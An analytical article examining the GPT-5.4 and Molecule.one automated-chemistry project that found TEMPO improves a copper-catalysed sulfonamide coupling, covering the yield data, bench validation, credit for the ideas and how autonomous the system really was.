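In the project's headline result, mean estimated yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2% when two equivalents of TEMPO were added to the recipe with 20 mol% copper. The hit rate rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, or from 15 to 36 of the 96 pairs. This comparison is cleaner than the first campaign's because only the TEMPO differs.

The 16.6% and 25.2% yields both come from the second campaign. OpenAI introduces them with the phrase "across two cycles of experimentation", which could suggest that the yield rose from the first figure to the second between rounds.

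The winning recipe was the best of 52, so luck may have raised its yield a little. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because Rzymkowski and colleagues found in the grid that mean yield generally rose with the dose of TEMPO at most copper levels. Extra copper without TEMPO also helped, but much less.

By contrast, the mean estimated yield of deboronation at 20 mol% copper fell from 37.3% without TEMPO to 30.2% with two equivalents. Even under the best conditions, the reaction made more of the unwanted oxidation product than of the desired product. The yield of another side reaction, in which two boronic acids couple with each other, stayed between 2.2% and 5.9%.

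Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that TEMPO may work by protecting the boronic acid. This fits the data, since deboronation fell by 7.1 percentage points, close to the 8.6-point gain in product. But TEMPO could instead speed up the coupling, so that the boronic acid forms product before it has time to decompose, which would also reduce deboronation. Measuring product and deboronation at the end of an 18-hour reaction can't distinguish these explanations. Taking samples during the reaction could, as could heating the boronic acid with copper and TEMPO but no sulfonamide.

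The related compounds narrow down the explanation slightly, because neither a bulky ring nor an unpaired electron was enough by itself to match TEMPO's performance. 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, in which an OH group replaces one of TEMPO's hydrogens, performed about as well as TEMPO, with slightly more deboronation. Pentamethylpiperidine, which has a similar bulky ring but isn't a radical, did much worse. 4-oxo-TEMPO also did much worse, even though it is a radical.

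4-hydroxy-TEMPO could be useful in practice because the plastics industry already uses it in bulk, it costs much less than TEMPO, and it washes out with water. But the laboratory tested it only at one equivalent with 10 mol% copper, so it is not known whether it can replace TEMPO in the best recipe. OpenAI presents the substitution as a finding of the round that "the system" proposed. Rzymkowski and colleagues write that TEMPO's success "prompted us to investigate" related compounds, and cite a 2025 paper that had used 4-hydroxy-TEMPO in a similar reaction. No source identifies who suggested it.

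### 83% or 92% of the sulfonamides

OpenAI reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides, which means seven of the eight boronic acids and ten of the twelve sulfonamides. Rzymkowski and colleagues name one exception among the boronic acids, B01, which matches OpenAI's figure. They also name only one exception among the sulfonamides, S04, which would mean that eleven of the twelve improved, or 92%.

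OpenAI's figure is therefore the less favourable one. A second sulfonamide may have stayed level or fallen by an amount too small to mention. The authors wrote that the exceptions "appear slightly worse", which is loose enough to allow this. The two documents could also have used slightly different versions of the data. The preprint gives the main result as 16.6% and 25.2% in one place and 16.7% and 25.3% in another.

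Both percentages are based on average yields. A sulfonamide counts as improved if its mean yield over eight boronic acids went up, even if its yield fell with three of them. Neither document gives the share of the 96 individual pairs that improved, which would be more useful to a chemist deciding whether to try TEMPO on a particular pair.

TEMPO helped most with electron-poor boronic acids. Two boronic acids with basic nitrogen groups, B01 and B07, gave poor yields. Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that the nitrogen may bind the copper and stop it from working. A third boronic acid, B02, has the same group as B01 in a different position on the ring but reached a mean yield of 21% with TEMPO. The researchers think its nitrogen may hold the copper next to the bond that has to break. They did not test these explanations, and the trace ends too early to show whether any of them came from GPT-5.4.

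### Who chose the final recipe

Choosing two equivalents of TEMPO and 20 mol% copper took little judgement, because that combination had the highest mean yield in the grid. It is also in the corner of the grid, so the real optimum may lie outside it. The laboratory didn't test more than two equivalents of TEMPO, and in the second campaign it tried 40 mol% copper only without TEMPO.

Rzymkowski and colleagues "decided to keep solvent and base intact" and left further optimisation to future work, although replacing potassium carbonate with potassium phosphate and diglyme with n-butanol had both shown an "early benefit". The laboratory had tried each change separately, with one equivalent of TEMPO and 10 mol% copper. An obvious third round would have combined them with the higher doses.

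The decision about when to stop and publish looks like the most human one at this stage, because it depends on time and money as well as chemistry. But "we" covers 22 authors, and no source records which of them decided or whether GPT-5.4 had recommended a third round.

### Would the original plan have found TEMPO?

GPT-5.4's published plans paired TEMPO with 1 mol% copper, and the version that gives a TEMPO dose lists 0.2 equivalents. The closest match in the second campaign used 2.5 mol% copper and 0.25 equivalents of TEMPO, with a different solvent and base. Rzymkowski and colleagues report that TEMPO still helped at 2.5 to 10 mol% copper, but they don't discuss this combination separately.

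At 20 mol% copper, two equivalents of TEMPO added 8.6 percentage points to the mean yield. If the benefit grew in proportion to the dose, 0.2 equivalents would add roughly 0.9 points. The gain could be larger, because the first small amount of an additive often helps the most. Air might also have regenerated the TEMPO, but then a small dose should have worked almost as well as a large one in the second campaign. Instead, yields generally kept rising up to two equivalents.

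One advantage of GPT-5.4's plan was its 500 pairs. Suppose the change in yield from adding TEMPO varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average over 500 pairs would then have an uncertainty of about 0.45 points, and a gain of 0.9 points would be twice that. Such a gain would hint at a real effect of TEMPO, but a slightly cooler shaker could produce a difference just as large.

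TEMPO would also have had to compete with other mild oxidants, because the sketched second round had room for only one, the best from the first round. In the real first campaign, reactions with a full equivalent of NMO had matched or slightly beaten those without an oxidant. If NMO had finished a fraction of a point ahead of the weaker dose of TEMPO, TEMPO would have been dropped from the project.

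A small dose of TEMPO might still have had a large effect if TEMPO works by restoring the copper. With 1 mol% copper, each copper atom has to go through 20 cycles to give a 20% yield, compared with two cycles at 10 mol%, so restoring it matters more. If TEMPO mainly protects the boronic acid, a small dose looks less promising, because the plan had more than seven molecules of boronic acid for each molecule of TEMPO.

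The original plan would probably have missed the effect or produced only a weak sign of it, so the fivefold increase in dose before the first campaign was one of the most important decisions in the project. No source credits that decision to anyone.

### How far scale explains the discovery

Jastrzębski attributes much of this "engineered serendipity" to the number of experiments. Molecule.one also uses the phrase in the title of a case study about finding drug candidates, so the phrase is part of the company's general argument for high-volume chemistry.

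The main comparison used two plates, or 192 reactions, and produced 15 hits without TEMPO and 36 with it. If the wells were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. They aren't entirely independent, because the pairs share molecules, but the effect is still clear. With ten pairs instead of 96, the same hit rates would give about two hits without TEMPO and four with it, a difference too small to be convincing.

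Testing all ten oxidants and a control on one recipe would have taken 11 plates, or 1,056 reactions. That is about a tenth of the project's total, but a chemist running three reactions a day would need almost a year to do them. Few chemists would spend that long testing a list of oxidants whose eventual winner had been included as a probe. To this extent, Jastrzębski is right that cheap experiments made the discovery possible.

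The smaller screen would also have needed the right recipe from the start, and nobody yet knew that potassium carbonate and diglyme would work well with TEMPO. Much of the first campaign tested different bases, solvents and amounts of copper, and much of the second measured how the benefit changed with dose.

Jastrzębski goes further and predicts that laboratories may explore "hundreds of plausible" hypotheses in parallel. This project doesn't show that, because it took only four proposals to the laboratory, and the one about oxidants compared ten additives. Most of the 10,080 reactions tested the same few ideas on more molecules and under more conditions.

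"Serendipity" also overstates the role of chance. The aim of the campaign was to find an oxidant that improved the coupling, and it found one. The surprises were which oxidant worked and that it reduced deboronation. The larger dose probably made the effect big enough to notice, whereas more reactions with GPT-5.4's 0.2 equivalents would have given a more precise measurement of a small effect.

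## What chemists did after the robot runs

The yields from the plates were estimates, based on volumes of less than 30 microlitres. Molecule.one's chemists ran 28 reactions by hand, with and without TEMPO, to see whether the effect held in ordinary glassware. People then wrote the manuscript, and four outside chemists read it before publication.

### Why chemists repeat reactions by hand

OpenAI gives two reasons for the repeat: very small experiments can produce effects that disappear at a larger scale, and chemists customarily check for this before a journal publishes their work. A third reason, specific to this project, is that the yields on the plates depend on a confidential calculation, whereas a chemist with a vial can purify the product and measure it directly.

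The 28 vials were a tiny share of the project's reactions, but together they used about 6.3 millimoles of sulfonamide, more than all 10,080 wells combined. One chemist would need a little over nine days to run the 28 reactions at three a day, the rate OpenAI uses for comparison.

Rzymkowski and colleagues describe the procedure in their Supporting Information. The chemist puts 0.225 millimoles of sulfonamide (53 milligrams of 2-bromobenzenesulfonamide, for example) into a dry 10-millilitre vial with 0.290 millimoles of boronic acid, copper acetate, potassium carbonate and, in half the vials, TEMPO. The chemist then adds 5.36 millilitres of DMA and diglyme, which brings the sulfonamide to 42 millimolar, three times the concentration on the plates, and stirs the mixture at 60 °C for 18 hours under a cap pierced with a needle to let in air.

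Before purifying the product, the chemists compared its LC-MS signal with that of an internal standard. They filtered the mixture, evaporated the solvents, washed out the copper with EDTA and separated the product on a silica column. They confirmed its structure with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged. NMR is stronger evidence than mass alone, because two different molecules can have the same mass. The chemists also used NMR to measure yields by comparing the product with a weighed standard, so they didn't need to predict how strongly each product absorbs light.

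The needle in the cap may have affected the comparison. Each sealed well on the plates held about four molecules of oxygen for every molecule of sulfonamide. The air above the liquid in a vial holds roughly one molecule of oxygen for every five of sulfonamide, and any more has to diffuse in through the needle. Reactions without TEMPO could have run short of oxygen, making TEMPO look more useful than it would in a well-aired flask. This can't explain the whole effect, since TEMPO also helped on the plates. Controls under pure oxygen would test this. According to OpenAI's reasoning trace, Doyle's laboratory used oxygen in its larger-scale recipe.

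### The fourteen pairs

The chemists ran two sets of experiments. The first compared the first campaign's best recipe with TEMPO (one equivalent, with 10 mol% copper) and its best recipe without TEMPO (40 mol% copper). The second used 20 mol% copper throughout and tested ten boronic acids, each with one of two sulfonamides. Nine of the ten acids had never been on the plates.

The table gives the results from Rzymkowski and colleagues. The signal columns show the size of the product's signal relative to the standard's. Values can be compared only within a row because different products absorb light differently. The pair numbers assume that OpenAI's chart follows the preprint's order, which fits the three failures Buntz lists from it (P03, P08 and P09).

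| Pair | Boronic acid | Signal without TEMPO | Signal with TEMPO | Change | Yield by NMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | 2-fluoropyridin-4-yl (electron-poor) | 0.50 | 1.87 | 3.7× | 10% → 33% |
| P02 | 6-(trifluoromethyl)pyridin-3-yl (electron-poor) | 2.26 | 7.21 | 3.2× | 27% → 59% |
| P03 | Phenyl | 2.60 | 2.12 | 0.8× | 49% → 42% |
| P04 | 6-chloropyridin-3-yl (electron-poor) | 2.19 | 6.63 | 3.0× | 36% → 99% |
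| P05 | Electron-poor | 0.79 | 2.17 | 2.7× | – |
| P06 | Electron-poor | 2.00 | 3.23 | 1.6× | – |
| P07 | Electron-poor | 2.00 | 3.57 | 1.8× | – |
| P08 | Electron-rich | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.9× | – |
| P09 | Electron-rich | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.2× | – |
| P10 | Electron-poor | 1.03 | 2.17 | 2.1× | – |
| P11 | Electron-poor | 1.30 | 3.85 | 3.0× | – |
| P12 | Electron-poor | 0.42 | 7.69 | 18× | – |
| P13 | Electron-rich | 7.14 | 12.50 | 1.8× | – |
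| P14 | Electron-poor | 1.69 | 3.57 | 2.1× | – |

Eleven of the 14 pairs improved, three of the first four and eight of the next ten. The improvement was more than twofold in all three from the first set and five from the second, which adds up to OpenAI's total of eight.

The count of eight is less certain than the count of 11. In the first set, LC-MS showed larger gains than NMR (3.2-fold versus 2.2-fold for P02). The second set has no published NMR yields, and two of the reactions counted as doublings, P10 and P14, improved only 2.1-fold. The preprint gives a single value for each reaction, with no repeats, so the 18-fold gain for P12 could partly reflect a problem with the control vial.

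On the bench, TEMPO helped with all ten electron-poor boronic acids but with only one of the other four. It had also helped most with electron-poor boronic acids on the plates. The bench success rate of 79% (11 of 14) therefore depends on which molecules the chemists picked. If only half had been electron-poor, the same pattern would have given a rate of about 60%.

For the first set, the chemists chose pairs that had given relatively high yields with TEMPO on the plates. This makes sense for checking that a product is real, but it favours TEMPO. In phase 2, GPT-5.4 had recommended hand-testing examples "from every response class rather than only the highest-yielding reactions". The second set came closer to this recommendation because the chemists chose it to cover a range of boronic acids.

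The three failures count against TEMPO to different degrees. P03 gave slightly less product with TEMPO but needed only a quarter of the copper, which a chemist who wants to keep copper out of a drug might prefer. The amount of product barely changed for P08. It fell by more than three-quarters for P09 with the same amount of copper, and Rzymkowski and colleagues don't explain why.

Byrski told Buntz that the "very broad substrate scope" makes the method immediately usable in drug discovery. The bench results support this for electron-poor boronic acids, which include many of the nitrogen-containing rings common in drugs. For other boronic acids, a chemist would be wise to run a small test first. In XYZ, Byrski also said that the yield had more than doubled for over half of the substrates. This matches the bench results, where the yield more than doubled for eight of 14 pairs, but not the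 published plate results, where the mean yield rose by about half.

### One equivalent of TEMPO or two?

The TEMPO dose for the second set is 2 equivalents in the preprint's table, but 35.2 milligrams (0.225 millimoles), or exactly 1 equivalent, in the Supporting Information.

The Supporting Information may contain a copying error. Its procedure for the second set repeats the first almost word for word, with the copper changed, so someone may have forgotten to change the TEMPO as well. Two equivalents of TEMPO would also match the recipe that performed best on the plates. But if the lower dose is correct, the chemists never tested that recipe in the published bench work.

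In a related mistake, the preprint refers readers to the procedure from the first set for a milligram-scale version of the optimised recipe. That procedure uses half as much copper and TEMPO. A chemist who follows the reference will therefore run a different recipe from the one in the headline result, although XYZ says the paper describes the method in enough detail for any chemist to apply it.

### Did the first set come before the second campaign?

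The chemists probably began the first set of bench experiments before the second campaign ended. The conditions in that set all come from the first campaign, and chemists who already had the second campaign's results would have had little reason to use an older recipe. The preprint also describes the bench work before the second campaign, although papers don't always follow the order of events. However, OpenAI places the bench work after both campaigns, and Byrski told Buntz, "At the end, humans ran manual validation and wrote up the manuscript."

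The boronic acids also suggest that chemists planned the bench work before the second campaign ended. Rzymkowski and colleagues describe seven of the eight boronic acids used in that campaign, and neither the fluoropyridine in P01 nor the chloropyridine in P04 is among them. At most one of those two can be the eighth, so the other seems to be the boronic acid that ran out between the campaigns. Chemists planning bench work after the second campaign would have been less likely to choose it. The bench work may even have caused the shortage, because two vials used 0.58 millimoles of each boronic acid, compared with about 0.33 millimoles in the whole first campaign.

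If the first set did come first, the chemists could have known that one pair had gone from 36% to 99% before anyone committed nearly 5,000 more reactions to TEMPO. That would have been a good reason to continue, and would mean people played a larger part in the second campaign than the companies describe. The sources don't show whether the bench results reached GPT-5.4 or affected the new prompts. The second set probably came later, because its copper level and dose in the preprint match the second campaign's best recipe.

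### The manuscript and its "we"

In a post on X that appears in PulseAugur's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Accelerates Drug Discovery with Improved Chemical Reactions*, OpenAI wrote that the process took about two and a half months, plus half a month "for human chemists to write up the results". That total fits the three months between the first prompt and the outside review.

OpenAI writes in its announcement that GPT-5.4 "independently identified" primary sulfonamides and suggested mild oxidants. In the preprint, the 22 human authors present the same idea as a question of their own. The preprint does not mention GPT-5.4 or Maria AI, even in the acknowledgements.

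Rzymkowski and colleagues differ from GPT-5.4 in their reasoning as well as in the credit they give. They start from the problem that air can damage the boronic acid while restoring the copper, and ask whether a mild additive could improve the balance between the two effects. GPT-5.4 had asked whether air restored the copper too slowly when very little copper was present. It expected a mild oxidant to cause less damage than a harsh one, but did not predict that a mild oxidant would cause less damage than air alone.

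The introduction therefore fits the results better than the plan. Scientists often write introductions this way because readers want the clearest argument for an experiment, not its history. But here it makes TEMPO look like a prediction, when GPT-5.4 had included it only as a probe. Even so, the abstract and the conclusions both describe TEMPO's success as surprising.

Chemistry journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, so their absence from the author list is normal. It is less usual that the preprint's text doesn't mention them either, because journals generally expect authors to disclose substantial help from AI. OpenAI linked to the preprint from an announcement about an AI chemist, so the companies weren't hiding that help. A commentator in XYZ argues that intellectual property law will have to define the "authorial" role of an algorithm.

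Molecule.one took a different approach in its next project, with Google DeepMind. It lists the project's preprint as *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, a title that makes the AI's part clear.

### The search for earlier work

Byrski told Buntz that Molecule.one's search for earlier work, using CAS SciFinder and similar tools, was "thorough". Molecule.one's *Media* lists a collaboration with CAS, the publisher of SciFinder, announced in August 2023.

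The search supports a narrow claim. The two later studies that Rzymkowski and colleagues found are not close matches. One used solid copper in a continuous-flow reactor, and the other used 4-hydroxy-TEMPO to build fused rings from aminopyridines. Neither company has published the search terms or date, so the search could have come before the experiments, to check the proposal, or afterwards, to support the paper.

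Such a search can miss earlier results because chemists who use TEMPO as a probe for radicals often report the test in a sentence or a supplementary table. If TEMPO had raised the yield in one of these tests, the database might not list the reaction as a TEMPO method. An isolated result like that would not undermine the claim that this was the first broad test, but it would make the effect less surprising.

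### The four outside chemists

The team shared its results with four chemists on 4 June, 13 days before the announcement. Patrick Lam co-discovered the reaction and had tried TEMPO in it. Abigail Doyle led the 2025 study that supplied the baseline conditions and much of GPT-5.4's case for sulfonamides. The other two were Timothy Cernak, a medicinal chemist at the University of Michigan known for high-throughput experimentation, and Mikołaj Chromiński.

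Few people could judge the novelty better than Lam and Doyle. Lam would notice errors in the description of his early experiments, and Doyle knows how sulfonamides behave in this coupling. But both have a stake in the topic, because the project extends their own research. Neither company has said who selected the reviewers or whether it paid them. At a journal, an editor chooses the reviewers and can reject the paper.

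The companies describe the reviewers' assessments with varying enthusiasm. OpenAI writes that the assessments supported its view that the result was new and worth sharing. Byrski said the reviewers had confirmed that the result met the novelty criteria for publication, and Jastrzębski writes that they judged it "impactful and novel". The authors thank the four reviewers only for comments and feedback.

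The only published assessment is a short quotation in OpenAI's announcement, in which Cernak praises "a nicely general substrate scope". This praise is generous, since the recipe left 60 of the 96 pairs at or below a 30% estimated yield, but it is fairer as a comparison with the recipe without TEMPO, which left 81 pairs in that range. No source reports that any of the four repeated an experiment or saw the raw data.

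### Publication and replication since June

OpenAI published the preprint on its own website. In early December 2026, Molecule.one's list of papers included the later Google project, which was on the preprint server ChemRxiv, but not the OpenAI preprint. The company's site mentioned no journal version and no replication by another laboratory. Six months is not long for a chemistry paper to pass through peer review, so the absence of a journal version is weak evidence about its quality. Molecule.one scheduled talks about the project in Gothenburg, Amsterdam and Warsaw in November, and another in San Diego in early 2027.

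OpenAI called independent replication "the stronger test". Repeating the bench work would be cheap because it needs no robot, only commercial chemicals and equipment that most synthetic chemistry laboratories have. A laboratory could run both doses of TEMPO to resolve the discrepancy, repeat each reaction, supply the controls with plenty of oxygen, add more electron-rich boronic acids, and include a comparison with the Doyle group's best recipe.

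## What "near-autonomous" meant, and how similar systems divide the work

OpenAI writes that the workflow was not fully autonomous because human chemists made important decisions throughout. They steered the model, corrected experimental details, helped prepare supplies and reagents, and repeated key experiments by hand. OpenAI doesn't define "near-autonomous" or specify how much human involvement the term allows.

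The list is also incomplete. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI adds that people wrote the steering and grading prompts and chose the four proposals, but it leaves out the manuscript and the search for earlier work, which Byrski mentioned to Buntz. People did most of their work near the start and end of the project, so "near-autonomous" describes the middle, from the grid of conditions to the table of yields, better than it describes the whole.

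OpenAI says the project is not evidence that AI can "independently run a chemistry research program from end to end", because human judgment remained essential and the work depended on a specialised laboratory. A better model might need less human guidance, but it would still need Maria Lab or a similar lab, with reagents in stock and people to load them.

### Rival descriptions

Molecule.one goes further on its homepage, writing that GPT-5.4 and Maria AI "picked the research area, generated proposals, rated them, and ran the experiments", without mentioning people. Generating and rating proposals matches OpenAI's account, but "picked the research area" is true only of the sulfonamides, since people chose the Chan–Lam coupling. Molecule.one also varies its label, offering "near-autonomous research" on the homepage and "deep autonomous research" in the text for prospective partners.

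Jastrzębski writes that the system "operated largely autonomously". He argues that GPT-5.4 had an open-ended goal, while the models in many earlier demonstrations chose from a fixed menu of additives or conditions. This is a fair point, because a system can run for weeks without a person and still have very little freedom, as when a program searches 1,000 preset recipes for the best one. GPT-5.4 went from green solvents to boric acid and then to oxidants, which no preset list would have covered. But its freedom shrank as the project went on. By phase 3, the chemists had fixed the substrates and the structure of the plan, and the model was mostly deciding which six oxidants to compare.

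Byrski made the boldest claim, telling XYZ that the project had reached "the highest level of AI autonomy in science to date" in proposing ideas and testing them in a laboratory, without a critical role for humans. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that human judgment was "essential" to the project. Perhaps Byrski meant only that no chemist supplied the key idea, and the published documents support that reading. Taken in its ordinary sense, though, the claim is wrong, because GPT-5.4 turned to oxidants only after chemists asked for different conditions. Byrski was also speaking to a business publication while preparing to raise money in the United States, and he gave humans a larger role in his account to Buntz, a trade journalist.

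OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky, who co-wrote the preprint, made a more restrained claim. He told Buntz that a model can "contribute across the research loop" and credited the result to a combination of the model, specialised agents, laboratory equipment and expert chemists.

XYZ also printed comments from two outside experts, who disagree about how much the machines should do. One compared the TEMPO proposal to AlphaGo's Move 37 and saw the project as evidence that AI models can produce original ideas. The other supports using AI agents in drug research but considers people essential to the decisions. This expert worries that chemists who rely on algorithms will lose the ability to work without them, and that a company's production could then stop if a supplier withdraws.

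The same expert dislikes calling algorithms "synthetic chemists" because it suggests a competition with human chemists. Jastrzębski seems to share some of this concern. In the Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article, Сизов reported him as saying that Molecule.one is not copying the human process of discovery and that what it is building need not compete with people.

### Where the system sits on a scale of autonomy

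Researchers had terms for this kind of system before OpenAI used "near-autonomous". In a 2025 review, Formica, Wu and colleagues describe self-driving laboratories as combining robotics, AI and data science to automate a full cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing. The OpenAI project did fairly well by this standard, since software did much of the designing and analysing, and machines did most of the making and testing. But the cycle doesn't include choosing what to work on or checking the result by another method, so a project can automate all of it and still depend on people for both.

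Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani, in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science* (2024), sort such laboratories into four levels:

- Piecewise: the algorithm and the equipment are separate. A person carries the results to the algorithm and its next choices back to the laboratory.
- Semi-closed-loop: the algorithm and the equipment exchange data directly, but a person still has to do something in each round, such as taking a measurement or resetting the apparatus.
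- Closed-loop: the system runs the experiments, resets itself, analyses the data and chooses what to do next without a person.
- Self-motivated: the system also sets its own scientific aims. Volk and Abolhasani knew of no laboratory that had reached this level.

Molecule.one advertises that its data pipeline from laboratory to AI is fully automated. If that was true of this project, the system was semi-closed-loop, because people prepared solutions and perhaps moved the plates. But GPT-5.4 belongs to another company, so the results may not have reached it automatically. A chemist may have exported a table and pasted it into a prompt, which would make the link piecewise. OpenAI writes only that Maria "returned structured results" to the model. Either way, the system was not closed-loop, because by Byrski's account people approved the experiments in both cycles.

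GPT-5.4 also did some top-level work when it chose a class of molecules and wrote its own hypotheses within the reaction it was given. The system was therefore close to the top of the scale for ideas but in the lower half for operation, and a single rank would hide this. Language models have made proposing a research topic easier to automate than carrying a plate across a room. The scale treats setting aims as the last thing to be automated, which made sense when laboratory software could optimise a recipe but not read the literature.

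The system also completed only two cycles of experiments. Some self-driving laboratories choose a new experiment after every result, so waiting for approval each time would slow them severely. Maria Lab ran about 5,000 reactions before the next experiments had to be chosen. With so few decisions to approve, human review added very little time. If the system had chosen new conditions after each of its 105 plates, it would have needed 105 approvals, and the companies would have had a much stronger reason to drop them.

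Google DeepMind used a simpler set of grades for Co-Scientist, its AI system for generating hypotheses. In 2026, the company extended Co-Scientist so that it could also plan experiments, run equipment and write papers, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site citing an article in *The Decoder*. DeepMind then tried the system in three fields. The work was human-led in materials science, collaborative in biology and fully autonomous in computer science.

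In the materials project, Co-Scientist worked with a semi-automatic furnace on a new recipe for a very thin layered material, which the existing method could make only with a hazardous etching step. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the furnace produced a layered structure close to the target, though the researchers had not yet confirmed how its atoms were arranged. The OpenAI project had far fewer rounds of feedback, with two steering prompts before the laboratory work, but people also chose the proposals and checked the product, so "collaborative" is probably the best description.

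Google's fully autonomous example came from the one field where an experiment can be a computer program, which runs without anyone filling a vial or loading a furnace. Some of the difference between the grades may therefore come from the kind of experiment rather than from how well the AI reasons about each subject.

### The answer depends on what is counted

The same project can look almost fully automated or mostly human, depending on the measure.

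| What is counted | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions run | 10,080 | 28 |
| Sulfonamide used in those reactions | About 4 millimoles | About 6.3 millimoles |
| Research proposals written | Thousands | None that the companies mention |
| Proposals approved for the laboratory | None | 4 |

Machines ran 99.7% of the reactions but used only about 39% of the sulfonamide. Neither figure is a good guide to autonomy. OpenAI's comparison with a decade of a chemist's work also counts actions, and the count would be the same if a person had planned every well. For many years, drug companies have used robots to run large screens under close human direction.

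Decisions are a better measure, but they are harder to count. GPT-5.4's choice of sulfonamides and its inclusion of TEMPO were both necessary for this result. The chemists' request for different reaction conditions and the unattributed fivefold increase in the dose of TEMPO were probably necessary too. A count would also have to weight each decision. Removing DMSO took one instruction and affected every well, while choosing between two similar bases might have changed almost nothing.

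Another way to measure autonomy is to count the points where the work would have stopped without a person. There were about nine: the opening prompt, the reviews after each of the three phases, the check of the laboratory plan, the preparation of supplies, the go-ahead for the second campaign, the bench tests and the manuscript. By this measure, the project looks much less autonomous than the term "near-autonomous" suggests.

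But this overstates the importance of some steps. If a chemist had approved every plan without reading it, the system could not have continued without that person, even though they contributed nothing. This also understates the importance of steering. Without steering, the harness could have passed its highest-ranked proposals straight into the next phase, and the work would have continued in a different direction, probably with an experiment on boric acid.

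A more useful test is whether a different person in the same job would have changed the result. Any competent person could have loaded the reagents without changing it. A different chemist choosing four proposals from the short list would almost certainly have changed it, because they might have passed over the one about oxidants. By this test, people contributed much less than the number of stopping points implies, but their contributions came at points that determined which discovery the project could make.

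### The same laboratory with Google's Gemini 4

Molecule.one's next project comes close to testing this question. The company kept Maria and its laboratory but replaced GPT-5.4 with Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. In *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, the trade site chemeurope.com reports that the two teams invented and confirmed a process, labelled G-M1-001-RA, "near-autonomously" in 31 days.

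The work began on 2 October 2026. According to Сизов, the team asked Gemini and Maria for new ideas, much as a professor would advise a graduate student. For example, the team suggested that they consider new reagents that might make a new reaction possible. It also asked for a "one-pot" method, in which every step takes place in the same vessel, because this costs less.

Three days later the system produced a detailed plan to join two common building blocks and then remove a single nitrogen atom, leaving a direct bond between two carbons. Chemists call this kind of change skeletal editing because it alters the frame of a molecule and not just the groups attached to it. It is difficult because the reaction has to cut out one atom, close the gap and leave the rest of the molecule unchanged. The resulting structure appears in many drugs and drug candidates, so a cheap way to make it would be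 useful.

Sources disagree about who chose the nitrogen atom. Сизов credits the choice to Gemini and Maria, while *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия* presents the removal of nitrogen as part of the task that people had set. Сизов's version is probably right, since it is more detailed and draws on the scientific paper. If so, the system found the problem itself, as well as looking for a method to solve it.

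The first run, of the 384 experiments Maria had planned on 12 October, was disappointing. Some wells contained promising intermediates, molecules that form on the way to the product, but the nitrogen was still there.

Maria analysed the data, but human chemists found out what had gone wrong. They tested the products and discovered that two starting ingredients, present in nearly all of the 384 experiments, were incompatible. Neither they nor the AI had noticed this beforehand. One experiment without the ingredient that caused the problem had worked.

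The chemists then ran several reactions by hand and went back to Gemini and Maria for a second set of experiments. They told the system to replace the ingredient and adjust the other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In one of the last runs, the complete one-pot version produced the wanted change in six of seven attempts. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked on a broad range of starting materials.

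The idea and the experimental plan together took roughly a tenth of the 31 days, so faster planning would have saved very little time. The published accounts don't explain the week between the idea and the plan for the robots. After the analysis of the first run, the diagnosis, repairs and later experiments took another 12 days.

### What changed when the model changed

Gemini's project took about a third as long as GPT-5.4's and produced a new process rather than an improvement to an existing one. This doesn't show that Gemini 4 is better at chemistry, because the problem was different, Molecule.one had already done one such project, and Maria may have improved in the meantime. A fair comparison would give both models the same prompt and the same number of reactions, and neither company has reported one.

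The two projects used different models but divided the work in much the same way. People set a direction, the AI chose the topic and wrote the plan, chemists corrected the plan, and robots ran it. Both AI plans contained ingredients that were likely to interfere with one another. Chemists spotted the problem with DMSO in GPT-5.4's plan before the first reaction, but they found the incompatibility in Gemini's plan only after the experiment had failed. This type of mistake seems to be a weakness of the approach, or at least of the models available in 2026, rather than of GPT-5.4 alone.

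The experiment counts Сизов gives add up to 487, about a twentieth of the 10,080 in the OpenAI project, so a discovery of this kind does not require a large screen. Luck and variety still helped, because a random quarter of the first 384 experiments would have had a 75% chance of missing the one that worked. Without that result, chemists might still have diagnosed the incompatibility, but they would have had no example of a way around it.

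The companies were more open about the AI's mistakes this time. The team reported that the AI hallucinated when interpreting papers it had cited, which is a serious problem when the same AI judges whether an idea is new. The team suggested that more computing power would fix some of the faults and that others would require better agents. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.4 includes no comparable list of faults, though Jastrzębski did criticise the model's chemical reasoning.

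Catalogues of compounds that suppliers offer to make to order also provide an independent check on novelty. According to chemeurope.com, most of the drug-like structures that the process delivers have no exact match in two large catalogues, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. This is easier to verify than a reviewer's opinion, but it is a modest test, because a catalogue may contain a close relative, and a compound missing from a catalogue may still be in the literature.

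### Earlier systems

Before OpenAI worked with Molecule.one, it and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. They worked on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery from broken-up cells and depends on the amounts of many ingredients. In February 2026 the companies reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%.

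That project was closer to a closed loop than the one with Molecule.one, because results went back to the model six times and shaped each new batch. But people had chosen the process and the measure of success, leaving GPT-5 to search for a better recipe. GPT-5.4 had fewer rounds but a wider choice of what to investigate, so it would be misleading to call either project simply "more autonomous" than the other.

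Two systems from 2023 influenced much of this work. One was Coscientist, built by Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes at Carnegie Mellon University, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. It is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist. According to the US National Science Foundation article *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, Coscientist's software modules could search for information about compounds, read the manuals for laboratory robots, write the code for an experiment and analyse the data. In one test, it planned how to make common substances such as aspirin and ibuprofen.

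Coscientist also ran two well-known coupling reactions on an Opentrons OT-2, the same type of robot that Maria Lab uses. The researchers moved the plates by hand but made no decisions during the experiment. In Molecule.one's projects, people helped with the physical work but also reviewed and corrected the plans. Coscientist was arguably more autonomous once it had a task, but its task was much easier because chemists already knew that both reactions worked.

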